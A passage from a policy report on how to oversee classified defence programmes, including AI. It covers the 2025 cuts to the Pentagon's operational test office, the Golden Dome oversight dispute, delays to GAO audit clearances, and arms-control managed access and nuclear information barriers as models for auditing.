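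The 1983 law also gave the Director two ways to hold up a major programme. Operational testing could not begin until the Director had approved the test plan in writing, including its projected funding. The department could not decide to move beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches used partly for testing, until the armed services and appropriations committees had received the Director's report on the results. In it, the Director had to say whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. In 1989, Congress moved these rules from the office's founding section to a separate section on operational testing.

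The Director has more power over how a weapon is tested than over whether it is bought. The Director can refuse to approve a test plan he or she thinks is too easy, which is oversight as NASA defines it, but can only report the view that a weapon has failed. The department must wait for that report before it moves to full production, but the law lets officials buy the weapon even if the report is unfavourable. At that stage, the Director's influence comes from Congress having read the same findings.

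These duties apply to programmes with more than $525 million of research and development, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion of procurement, according to Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). The office also keeps an "oversight list", which includes smaller programmes that it has chosen to supervise.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military personnel, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service. Within seven days, all other civilian staff were to receive redundancy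 notices and the office's support contractors were to stop work. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, previously the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

Hegseth wrote in the memo that he was making the changes because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year, and he told Quade to keep the office in compliance with the law.

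A serious argument behind this is that independent testing takes time, and troops waiting for a better weapon have to fight with the old one. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the test office's work may well have duplicated what the services did. But nobody can tell whether faster buying has reduced risk in operations without realistic tests of what the department bought.

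The memo does not list the functions that the review considered non-statutory, and the department has not provided that detail since. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross were still asking for the studies behind the reorganisation and the savings estimate. Congress had separately given the office 60 days from the passage of the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the changes affected its testing work. Military Times noted that the office had not done so by May 2026.

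The distinction between statutory and non-statutory work is also less clear than it sounds. The law entitles the Director to records, but it does not specify how many staff should be available to read them or what rank the Director's deputies should hold. Hegseth could therefore cut posts and demote the deputies without changing the statute, even though the statutory duties depended on both. The Director still has every legal power the office had before May 2025, but how often and how well the staff can use those powers has changed.

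### The dispute over Golden Dome

Three days after the memo, Defense News cited several unnamed people familiar with the decision who said that the office's plan to supervise testing of Golden Dome had also contributed to the cuts. Golden Dome is a planned missile shield with sensors and interceptors on the ground and in space. The government then expected it to cost $175 billion, far above the threshold for mandatory oversight.

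According to the sources, the office's acting director, Raymond O'Toole, told senior leaders that he intended to put Golden Dome on the oversight list, normally a routine step. Officials worried that the office would slow the programme and make it more expensive, and took their concerns to the White House. One source said someone told the office that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The sources also described long-standing friction between the office and the services, and called the Golden Dome decision the final provocation.

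The account is plausible because several people gave it, and the order came soon after O'Toole's notice and replaced him. But the sources spoke anonymously and may have had a personal stake through friends or jobs, and the memo does not mention Golden Dome. Later retellings have also strengthened the claim. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* described concerns about Golden Dome as the primary cause of the cuts, whereas the original story said "in part". The public evidence supports, at most, the claim that these concerns were part of the cause.

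The cuts did not put Golden Dome beyond the office's reach either. Quade wrote to Warren on 5 August 2025 that the office would work with "the relevant stakeholders" to decide the appropriate level of oversight. This wording is a little worrying because the most obvious stakeholders are the people who run the programme, and an overseer who negotiates with them over the level of scrutiny has begun to give up the power to choose what to examine. Still, the office seems to have kept Golden Dome on its oversight list, since it was not among the removals Breaking Defense named that October. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated 2 July, requires a government access card, and the office took down the links to its annual reports later that month.

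The test office stopped overseeing several programmes on which the Golden Dome missile shield might depend. Warren and Norcross named satellites that detect missile launches, a second batch of a military satellite network, and an upgraded early-warning radar. The shield needs sensors to find a missile before an interceptor can hit it. If the office oversees Golden Dome but not the sensors, it may have to take the services' word for how well the sensors perform, or test them again as part of the whole system.

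Congress has since required some testing oversight by law. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome* (September 2025) reported that a Republican-controlled Senate committee wanted the test office to oversee an assessment of the shield, while the House bill had no similar language. The act that passed in December requires the test office Director's annual report to assess operational testing of the "command and control and data integration architecture" (the software that links sensors to weapons) for defending the homeland against missiles. The provision does not mention Golden Dome by name.

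The programme also tested that software first. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the first large-scale tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to Easley (2026), in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*. The new duty therefore covers work already under way. The duty does not cover the interceptors, although an older law requires the office to assess the existing ballistic missile defence system and its planned elements every year. Key details of Golden Dome remain largely classified, as MeriTalk's *Sen King* reported after a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, and the programme had briefed the Congressional Budget Office only four days before the hearing.

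### How much the office shrank

Published figures for the cuts differ, mostly because people counted different things. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review that Congress requested, shows that the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, a net fall of 92, or 35 per cent. The list had ranged from 237 to 266 programmes in the four years to 2024.

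Quade attached a list of 251 programmes to his letter of 5 August 2025. Two days later the office's website carried a new list, dated 31 July, which by Warren and Norcross's count left out 94 of those programmes, or 37 per cent. The lawmakers said this raised concerns that his reply was "purposely inaccurate". An official may simply have attached an old file, but a senator on a committee that oversees the Pentagon had still received a list that was already out of date.

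Subtracting 94 from 251 leaves 157, 16 fewer than GAO's figure for the year. POGO (the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group) gives a lower figure, 152. The office may have added programmes after July, or GAO may have used a list from another date. The lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether it added any. By all three counts, the office dropped more than a third of its list within about a year.

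The staffing figures are harder to reconcile. The rows of GAO's unit-by-unit table of authorised civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Yet most press reports, and the lawmakers quoting the same GAO review, give 126 authorised posts before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that 106 of these were filled. The missing 37 posts may have belonged to units that the table leaves out, though this is a guess. Military Times reported that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, and the table has no row for one of them, which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

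Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reported a third count, given by a defence official when the order came out, of 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military personnel). This was a count of people rather than posts, some of which were presumably empty.

| What was counted | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes listed, by fiscal year | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | GAO |
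| Programmes listed, summer 2025 | 251 | 157 (251 less 94) | Lawmakers, in Breaking Defense |
| Programmes listed, summer 2025 | 251 | 152 | POGO |
| Civilian posts, sum of the units in GAO's table | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025); 45 (January 2026) | GAO |
| All authorised civilian posts | 126 (106 filled) | 30 | Breaking Defense |
| People on the staff | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 46 planned | Defense News |

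The recovery to 45 posts was uneven. The unit for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to 3 and then rose to 9, and the cyber unit went from 10 to 5 and back to 9. The unit for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The space unit gained more posts than any other after June 2025, which is odd if Hegseth's main purpose was to keep testers away from Golden Dome. Congress may have contributed to the cyber unit's recovery, since the December 2025 act bars the department from cutting the office's Cyber Assessment Program before October 2027 unless it first sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days.

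Shortening the list did not make up for the lost staff. GAO's figures give about 3.0 listed programmes per civilian post before the cuts and about 3.8 afterwards, based on the fiscal 2025 list and the number of posts in January 2026. The ratio was above 8 during the weeks when the office had 30 posts and still listed 251 programmes. If 126 is the better starting figure for posts, the initial ratio was 2.1 and the increase was much larger. The ratio is a crude measure because it leaves out military staff and contractors and gives a fighter aircraft and a radio equal weight.

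### What the office can still examine

Action officers, who are each responsible for assessing particular weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The gaps in their knowledge included electronic warfare, according to Military Times. An action officer who does not understand radar jamming can attend every test of a jammer and read every record, but will struggle to see that a test was too easy. The office then still has its right of access, but gets something closer to insight than oversight from it.

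The loss of contractors affected access more directly. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, managed the office's central store of raw test data under contract. When its work stopped, action officers lost access to the store for about two months, even though they had a legal right to the data throughout. GAO has asked whether the department needs its own repository so that the office no longer depends on a contractor's.

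The office's influence also depended on rank. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them a standing roughly equal to that of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. After the cuts, action officers without supervisory rank took on the deputies' roles in addition to their own. According to GAO, as quoted by Senator Warren's office, the senior posts were part of why the services saw the office as relevant to decisions. A general can more easily put off a request from a junior official, even when the statute entitles that official to see the information.

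GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight and raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Much of its evidence came from action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, although the staffing data are consistent with their accounts. Quade, by contrast, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations."

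The fall of 92 in the number of listed programmes overstates the oversight lost, because a cancelled programme needs no tester. GAO learned that the office had removed programmes because testing was complete, because the department had cancelled or merged them, or because the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. A programme that leaves the list may still go through its own service's tests, but it loses the outside judgment on whether those tests were hard enough.

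Congress has tried to restore the office's capacity as well as its duties. The December 2025 act requires the Secretary to request "sufficient" money each year for the Director to carry out the office's statutory responsibilities. The lawmakers say the department is not meeting this requirement. But what counts as sufficient is open to argument, and the Secretary prepares the request.

### Programmes the law does not require it to examine

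The Pentagon can also avoid the test office by buying a weapon through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. By February 2026 about 110 efforts were using this route, and only 15 of them were on the oversight list. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to supervise more middle-tier efforts.

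The fast track lies outside the office's formal mandate, so the office can choose whether to list these programmes, but it has little capacity to do so. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, in which crews shoot at a system or its parts to see whether it and its users would survive. GAO reported this as a concern, and a service may have an honest reason to want a weapon quickly. Still, the arrangement lets the audited party influence whether the auditor must be involved.

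Secrecy can have the same effect. The mandatory test rules apply to "major defense acquisition programs", and Title 10 defines that term to exclude any "highly sensitive classified program", as determined by the Secretary of Defense. A secret AI system for selecting targets could fall outside the rules even if the department spent billions of dollars on it. The Director's right to records contains no such exclusion, so the Director could still ask to see the test data and put the programme on the oversight list. But the law would not require anyone to wait for the Director's approval of the test plan, or for a report before full production, so the statute itself leaves the office with something close to insight.

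In June 2026, GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office provides oversight "in some form" for fast-track programmes and others outside the major category, such as classified ones, but it made no formal recommendation. The law does not name classified programmes, and in August Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how that affects which ones the office lists.

At present, if the test office never examines a classified programme, nobody has broken a rule, and most of Congress is unlikely to notice. A legal duty to examine it would at least make the omission a breach that a cleared committee could ask about. The main objection is again the risk of leaks, since some programmes are so small that even a handful of testers would noticeably increase the number of people who know about them. The phrase "in some form" allows for arrangements that limit this risk, such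 as having a few permanently cleared testers review each programme's plan and results.

The staff shortage is a more practical difficulty. The office has 45 civilian posts and too little secure workspace, and it already struggles with the programmes on its list. If Congress added classified programmes without adding people, the Director would be required to examine them but would have little time to do more than read what the programme offices sent.

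## Clearing the auditors and fixing the scope

An auditor with a legal right to see a secret record still has to get access to it. The audit body chooses its staff, a security agency clears them, the department reads them in, and someone arranges a room where they may open the files. The two sides also have to agree which programmes exist and which of them the audit covers. Any of these steps can take months, even if nobody refuses a request.

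Auditors can contest a refusal more easily than a delay, because a refusal comes from a named official on a known date. Often no single person is responsible for a delay, which may happen because an officer has changed jobs, a form has been sent back or a meeting has been postponed. Unless the auditors record what they asked for, when they asked and who had to act next, they will have little evidence to show Congress why their report is late.

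### Opening the audit and choosing staff

GAO usually opens an audit with a meeting called an entrance conference, where it sets out its questions, the records and people it needs, and any precautions such as security clearances. It expects the agency to schedule this meeting within 14 days of the request. At the Pentagon, a liaison office must first find an official in the right part of the department to take charge, so an audit can lose time before anyone discusses access.

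A Senate committee asked for figures on these delays. GAO (2020) found that the department scheduled 33 of 37 conferences on time in the last quarter of that fiscal year, compared with 25 of 35 in the first. The late ones took 15 to 27 days to schedule, because the department could not identify an official to take charge or the two sides had conflicting schedules. GAO listed every late audit by its job number and acknowledged that its own staff had been unavailable for one of the meetings. The count covered all kinds of Pentagon audits, and classified ones may well start more slowly. But auditors could keep a similar log for every later step, including delays they cause.

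The audit body can also cause delay by having too few suitable people to nominate. In 2008, 1,000 of GAO's 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, and 73 of those were also cleared for intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2008). No newer count appears to be public. POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* (2019) urged Congress to disclose how many legislative staff hold clearances and how long they wait for them.

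GAO's pool of candidates is probably shrinking. GAO used the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and has requested money for 3,210 in 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. It also expects a fifth of its supervisory analysts to be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2026. When a cleared analyst retires, the replacement may have to start the clearance process from the beginning.

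### Clearing them

The audited party rarely decides how long a clearance takes, but it may be more involved in the process than auditors would like. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, conducts most of the government's background investigations. In 2019, POGO understood that the CIA largely paid for congressional staff to get Top Secret clearances with access to intelligence. Neither arrangement is evidence that an agency has slowed a clearance to avoid scrutiny.

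The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency Performance Accountability Council, gives the official waiting times. High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from application to decision in January to March 2026, down from 220 days two quarters earlier. The target is 75 days. Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

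Contractors' staff appear to wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported in 2026 that defence contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, with 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A first Secret clearance took an average of 197 days. Part of the gap is because these averages include the slowest cases. High-risk investigations across the government, for example, averaged 67 days in April to June without the slowest tenth and 82 days with them.

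All these figures are somewhat uncertain. When GAO checked the government's clearance statistics for mid-2024, it found inaccurate and incomplete data. The problems included a calculation error that distorted timing figures and a failure to measure some of the time at the start of the process. GAO has also found that first Top Secret clearances took longer on average from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The improvement in 2026 is therefore recent, and the number of pending investigations had begun to rise again by the summer.

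People the government has already vetted can move much faster. The Pentagon takes up to two days to accept such a person from another organisation at the same or a lower level, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Many new employees can start work after a preliminary decision, while their vetting continues. That may let an auditor begin with unclassified papers, but it does not replace the current clearance that special access programmes require. An audit body that keeps some cleared staff in reserve could save half a year or more.

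If the clearing agency finds a candidate ineligible, the audit body can record the decision and plan around it. While a case is pending, the audit body has neither a cleared auditor nor a decision, so it should log each application's date and current stage.

### Reading them in

Once auditors are cleared, the owner of the secret controls how quickly they get access. The Pentagon's rules on special access programmes set no deadline for reading in GAO staff, so an official can leave a nomination unanswered without formally refusing it.

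Auditors already had this problem in 1989, when GAO published *Special Access Programs*, the unclassified summary of a secret report on a sample of about 30 programmes for acquiring weapons and other equipment. The number of Pentagon audit and inspection agencies reviewing special access programmes had risen from two to eight since 1978, but auditors still had difficulty getting their staff into programmes in time. The summary gives no figures for waiting times or refusals. Adding agencies may have made access harder, because each one needed places on access lists that officials were trying to keep short.

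Continuous vetting, the automated checks that have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, can now cause a further delay. At a 2026 meeting, industry representatives complained that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a special access programme, and that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, ClearanceJobs reported. An auditor with an unresolved alert would hold a valid clearance and still be unable to start, and the programme office could truthfully say that it had turned nobody away. One remedy is to agree at the entrance conference that a nomination unanswered after, say, 30 days counts as a refusal, which the auditors could then take to a senior official or to Congress.

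### Finding secure rooms and computers

Cleared auditors also need secure workspace, because they cannot take classified files back to an ordinary office. In June 2026 GAO asked whether the Pentagon test office needs more of it to oversee classified programmes. Extra staff would not solve a shortage of secure workspace and might make it worse.

Auditors without secure rooms of their own must use the audited party's, which lets that party decide when the rooms are available. The audited party can usually give a good reason for each lost day, so the auditors should record the hours they asked for and the hours they got. They also need computers more than most other auditors do, because testing a model requires running it on machines approved for that level of secrecy, with test software that security staff have agreed to admit. If that approval takes three months, the auditors may be unable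 to test anything during that time, even if they have every document they requested.

### Agreeing a list of what exists

Auditors need to know which programmes exist before they can choose which to examine. When GAO reviewed the Pentagon's special access programmes for *Special Access Programs* (1988), the Pentagon could not say how many it had. It kept no complete list, citing security, and no central office knew of them all. It also lacked a clear definition of such a programme, so two honest officials could have counted differently.

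The security argument had some force, since a single list of every secret programme would be valuable to a spy. But without such a list, the department could not assure an auditor, or its own Secretary, that nothing was missing. GAO described its 1989 sample as "generally representative", although it had found a year earlier that no full list existed. The military services may have had good enough lists of their own acquisition programmes to support that description, but readers of the public summary cannot check whether they did.

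The 1989 review found other gaps. The Air Force and Navy did not routinely send the Pentagon's policy office the required annual reports on their special access programmes. They also used "carve-out" contracts, which removed contractors' sites from the Defense Investigative Service's normal security inspections. By the Service's count, there were 63 of these contracts in 1971 and 1,061 in 1987. A carve-out kept the Service's inspectors away from a site without anyone having to refuse them a visit.

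GAO recommended that the policy office report to the Secretary of Defense at least once a year on organisations that broke the rules. The Pentagon preferred to report "as needed". GAO disagreed, because the long pattern of missing reports suggested that reporting as needed had not worked.

The department had centralised its oversight by 1992, so it should now be able to produce a better list. Classified AI may be harder to count, since the Pentagon's earlier inventory of AI activities left it out. Suppose a department lists 40 classified AI systems and the auditors examine 20 (invented figures), then report that they covered half. If another ten systems exist, the auditors covered only 40 per cent, and those ten had no chance of being selected. Even when the names are secret, auditors can ask a senior official to sign a statement of how many systems there are, including those withheld. The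 official may take weeks to produce the number, but if the official declined to sign, the auditors could record the refusal.

### Fixing the scope in writing

A dispute in 2020 shows why auditors and the audited party should agree early on what an audit covers. The Air Force was planning the Advanced Battle Management System, a network to link sensors on aircraft, ships, drones and other weapons. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), published on 16 April, criticised the Air Force for starting development without firm requirements, a plan for getting the technology ready, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the system. The Air Force had received $172 million for the work and was asking for $302 million more. It agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations.

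Six days later, General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, told reporters that the auditors had missed a December 2019 demonstration. He also suggested that they lacked access or clearance for the classified parts of the programme, many of them in space. If so, he said, their report covered only "a very small portion" of the system (Defense News).

Marie Mak, who led the review, disputed this. She told Air Force Magazine that her staff had the right clearances and had taken part in "numerous classified discussions", none of which changed the conclusion. They had not attended the demonstration but had requested and received information about it.

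GAO has the better case on its main finding. Unlike a secret satellite, a secret plan might have made up for the missing cost estimate, but Air Force officials had told GAO in December 2019 that no overall plan existed. After GAO sent the Pentagon its draft report, the Air Force produced a draft acquisition plan, which still lacked the system's overall capabilities, cost and schedule.

Goldfein's objection is stronger against GAO's findings on the technology. GAO judged that the December demonstration had shown some data transfer but had not directly addressed the purpose of one project, a gateway to let different aircraft and other platforms communicate. The Air Force counted 26 of the 28 technologies it tried that month as successes. Classified results could bear on GAO's judgment, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them the auditors saw. Mak said her staff had reviewed many secret programmes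 that "may or may not be related" to this one.

If Goldfein had been right about access, the Pentagon would have been largely responsible, because its own officials decide whom to read in. An audited party could keep auditors out and later dismiss their findings as incomplete. Nothing public suggests that the Air Force planned to do this. Goldfein said he was not criticising GAO, conceded that the Air Force had to share more, and offered to brief the auditors himself. Still, he cast doubt on the whole report without naming any classified fact that would have changed it.

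When GAO explained its methods, it described the documents and interviews behind the review but did not mention classified material, which left room for Goldfein's objection. Mak later told Defense Daily that the classification of some of the work "did not impact our review" of overall planning. Including that statement in the report would have answered the objection before Goldfein raised it.

A stronger scope statement would start with an agreement at the entrance conference. Here, the agreement could have specified that the audit would examine whether the whole system, including its classified parts, had a plan and a cost estimate. It could also have listed the classified parts open to the auditors and required the Air Force to identify, before publication, any secret document that might change the answer. In the final report, GAO would then have explained for each finding whether anything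 its staff had not seen could alter it. Unseen material probably could not have altered the finding that the cost estimate was missing, but it might have altered the finding on the demonstration. The Air Force could still have disagreed, but it would have had to explain why it had not produced the relevant document in time.

### Finding people who can audit classified AI

An audit of classified AI needs people who can complete all these steps and know how to test a model. US rules ordinarily limit clearances to citizens, and many AI specialists in the United States are foreign nationals. An audit body may therefore have to leave out its best evaluator even though no official has refused that person access.

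Nobody appears to publish a count of people who have both a clearance and the skill to evaluate frontier models. If an audit body employed 50 capable evaluators who held clearances at the rates GAO reported in 2008, about 16 would have Top Secret clearance and one would be cleared for intelligence. The numbers could be higher if the body recruited people for their clearances, or lower if many of its evaluators were not citizens. Many people with both the clearance and the skill probably work for the agencies and contractors that build classified systems, so an auditor hired from there may have to judge former colleagues.

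Clearance is also slow compared with AI development. A specialist who waits eight months for it may find that the agency has replaced the model. Auditors should therefore seek admission to the whole programme rather than to work on one version of a model.

An audit body can also have specialists without clearances design tests on the commercial version of a model, then have cleared auditors run those tests on the classified version. This makes more people available, but the cleared auditors may not recognise a strange result, and they cannot show it to the specialist who would. The company may have a similar problem if some of the engineers who trained the model are foreign nationals, because they may be unable to work on the classified version and so unable to tell an auditor how the agency's changes affected it.

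## Access terms that protect secrets without letting the host choose the evidence

Cleared auditors with an agreed scope still have to settle with the audited party what they may look at and in what form. If the audited party decides alone, the auditors see only what it selects, but it may refuse to let them in if it has no say. Arms-control negotiators face a harder version of this problem because their inspectors are often citizens of rival states and will never get a clearance. They usually let the host hide certain things while giving the inspectors some say over where they look and what counts as an adequate answer to their questions.

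### Managed access at a suspected chemical weapons site

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of breaking the ban. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then sends a team. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the team may inspect any facility, declared or not. Because a suspected site may also hold unrelated military or commercial secrets, the treaty provides for managed access, in which the host may shield those secrets but must offer other evidence about the suspected violation.

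*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the procedure from the treaty's Verification Annex. The annex is as legally binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

The accusing state chooses the site, draws a boundary around it and explains its suspicion. It may send an observer, but neither its citizens nor the host's may serve on the inspection team. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due to enter the country. The host may propose a different boundary, but it must enclose the whole of the original area. The host must still give access to that area, so arguing about the boundary gains it time but does not put any building off limits.

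At an undeclared site, the host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team enters the country. Together with the minimum notice, this means it can have five days to remove evidence. To guard against this, the treaty requires the host to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. They may film the traffic, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the boundary.

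These precautions leave some gaps. Nobody has to record departures for roughly the first day after the host learns of the inspection. Inspectors are never allowed to search people or personal cars, so someone could drive away with documents or a small flask, though removing a production line unnoticed would be much harder.

Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a map or scale sketch showing every structure on the site and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the results do not reveal what else the site makes.

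The host may also limit the inspectors to a certain number or percentage of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. The annex calls this "random selective access" and allows the same method inside a sensitive building. It lists the method among the host's protections, since most buildings or rooms stay closed to the inspectors. The method also helps the inspectors, because a host that does not know which places they will pick cannot clean up only those. How much it helps them depends on how many places they may enter.

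If the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion in another way and to show that anything covered or closed has no part in the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host has a right to protect national security but may not use it to conceal a breach of the treaty.

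The weakness of this duty is that nobody on the site can rule an effort unreasonable. The inspectors cannot force entry, and they have at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. The host can use up some of that time by arguing over individual rooms. The inspectors' remedy is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. The host sees a draft and may ask for unrelated confidential details to be left out, but the inspectorate decides whether to remove them.

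The procedure has almost no track record. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", and there appears to be no public account of a completed challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how a host with something to hide would behave once inspectors arrived.

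### Managed access for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places. A host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, or to meet safety and security requirements. But these arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

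This is a better test than reasonable effort because it depends on what the inspectors need to reach a conclusion. A host that covers half a building may have tried hard to help, but it has not met its obligation if the inspectors still cannot tell what the building is for. Cheating would show up as a mismatch between the country's declaration and what inspectors found. The protocol has been in use for many years, but the IAEA generally keeps visit details confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well managed access has worked.

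The United States accepted the protocol with a "National Security Exclusion", which lets it keep the IAEA away from activities of direct national security significance. Federal agencies decide when to use the exclusion, following principles developed for that purpose, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American version of the protocol. When the exclusion applies, the host does not have to give the inspectors an answer, as it still would under managed access. An access agreement can contain both managed-access clauses and exclusions, so auditors should read the exclusions first.

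### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Covering equipment works well when the secret has little to do with the inspectors' question, but badly when inspectors need to know something about the secret object itself. To confirm that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead, for example, inspectors need some evidence that the object in front of them is a warhead. But a nuclear-armed state would break its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it let them examine the warhead freely.

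An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures designed to solve this problem. It measures the object, compares the result with criteria both sides agreed in advance, and displays only an unclassified answer, such as pass or fail. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing one together in 2007. They describe the work in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

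Their device measures gamma rays from plutonium, which reveal the mix of isotopes (forms of the element with different masses). A host may regard the exact mix in its warheads as secret. The device therefore calculates the ratio *R* of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 without showing it to the inspectors, and compares it with an agreed threshold *T*. If *R* is greater than *T*, the plutonium counts as weapons grade and the device shows a pass.

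The host also has to prevent the inspectors from changing the threshold. If they could measure the same object repeatedly with a different *T* each time, each answer could halve the range in which *R* might lie. Ten measurements would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, if the device were accurate enough.

### Who builds the device and who certifies it

If the host builds the device, it could rig it to pass any object, while inspectors who build it could make it secretly store or transmit the full measurement. The inspectors therefore need to authenticate the device, or establish that its answers are genuine, and the host needs to certify that nothing else gets out. Each side's checks can undermine the other's. After the host has had the device to itself for a security check, the inspectors cannot be sure that it is unchanged, and the host may not let them take it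 away to find out once it has measured a real warhead.

Britain and Norway dealt with part of this problem by designing the device together from standard commercial components. They also wrote two versions of the software to see which would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a high-level language, which a program called a compiler must translate into machine instructions. Somebody could tamper with the compiler as well as the software. The other version is in assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions.

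Even when both sides design the equipment together, a particular unit may not follow the design. Norway and the United Kingdom described authenticating equipment and then keeping track of it as elaborate and time-consuming. One partial remedy would be to make several identical units and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart. A host that altered any unit would then risk the inspectors opening it.

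The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported the first field test, held in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspectors. The early work used substitutes for plutonium. In 2012 the team measured real samples at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The team then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

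These tests show that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Its results are harder to interpret for an unknown object in the field, and the two governments call the device a research tool. It does not appear to have been used in any real dismantlement. In a later exercise, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification found that information barriers were "potentially applicable" but that tough challenges remained (*Walkthrough Exercise Summary*).

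Even a reliable pass shows only that the container holds plutonium of the agreed grade, not that the plutonium is in a warhead. A host could put suitable plutonium in a container, pass the test and keep the weapon. Inspectors would be more likely to catch this if they could follow the warhead from where the military kept it, with seals and a record of everyone who handled it. Swapping the contents later would then break a seal or leave a gap in the record.

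### What happened when the host was too careful

In December 2010 Britain and Norway tested access arrangements at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Britain as host. The Norwegian inspectors had to get to know a storage building and plan how to monitor it. Under the instructions, the host had to put security first and respond to the inspectors' requests rather than volunteer help.

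The host withheld the building plans, described its function ambiguously and would not explain how the warhead container was made. Fire and explosives rules further reduced the inspectors' time inside and made it harder for them to talk to one another. They left unable to tell which routes someone might use to remove material, whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool the detector.

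Everyone in the exercise followed the rules. The host protected its secrets as instructed, and the inspectors got into the building but could not produce a suitable inspection plan. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that improvised visits would probably be of little use, because a cautious host would restrict them heavily. They recommended agreeing detailed procedures well in advance and considering why each piece of information was classified. For example, a host might be able to reveal part of a building's security system if it compensated with other security measures.

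This is a problem for challenge inspections, where the two sides negotiate access to each room on the spot. Inspectors who have to arrive quickly may have no alternative, but auditors of a known programme usually have time to agree procedures first.

The two governments also warned inspectors not to confuse trust in a host with confidence in their own ability to detect cheating. Auditors who work beside the same officials for years may be especially prone to this mistake.

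### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

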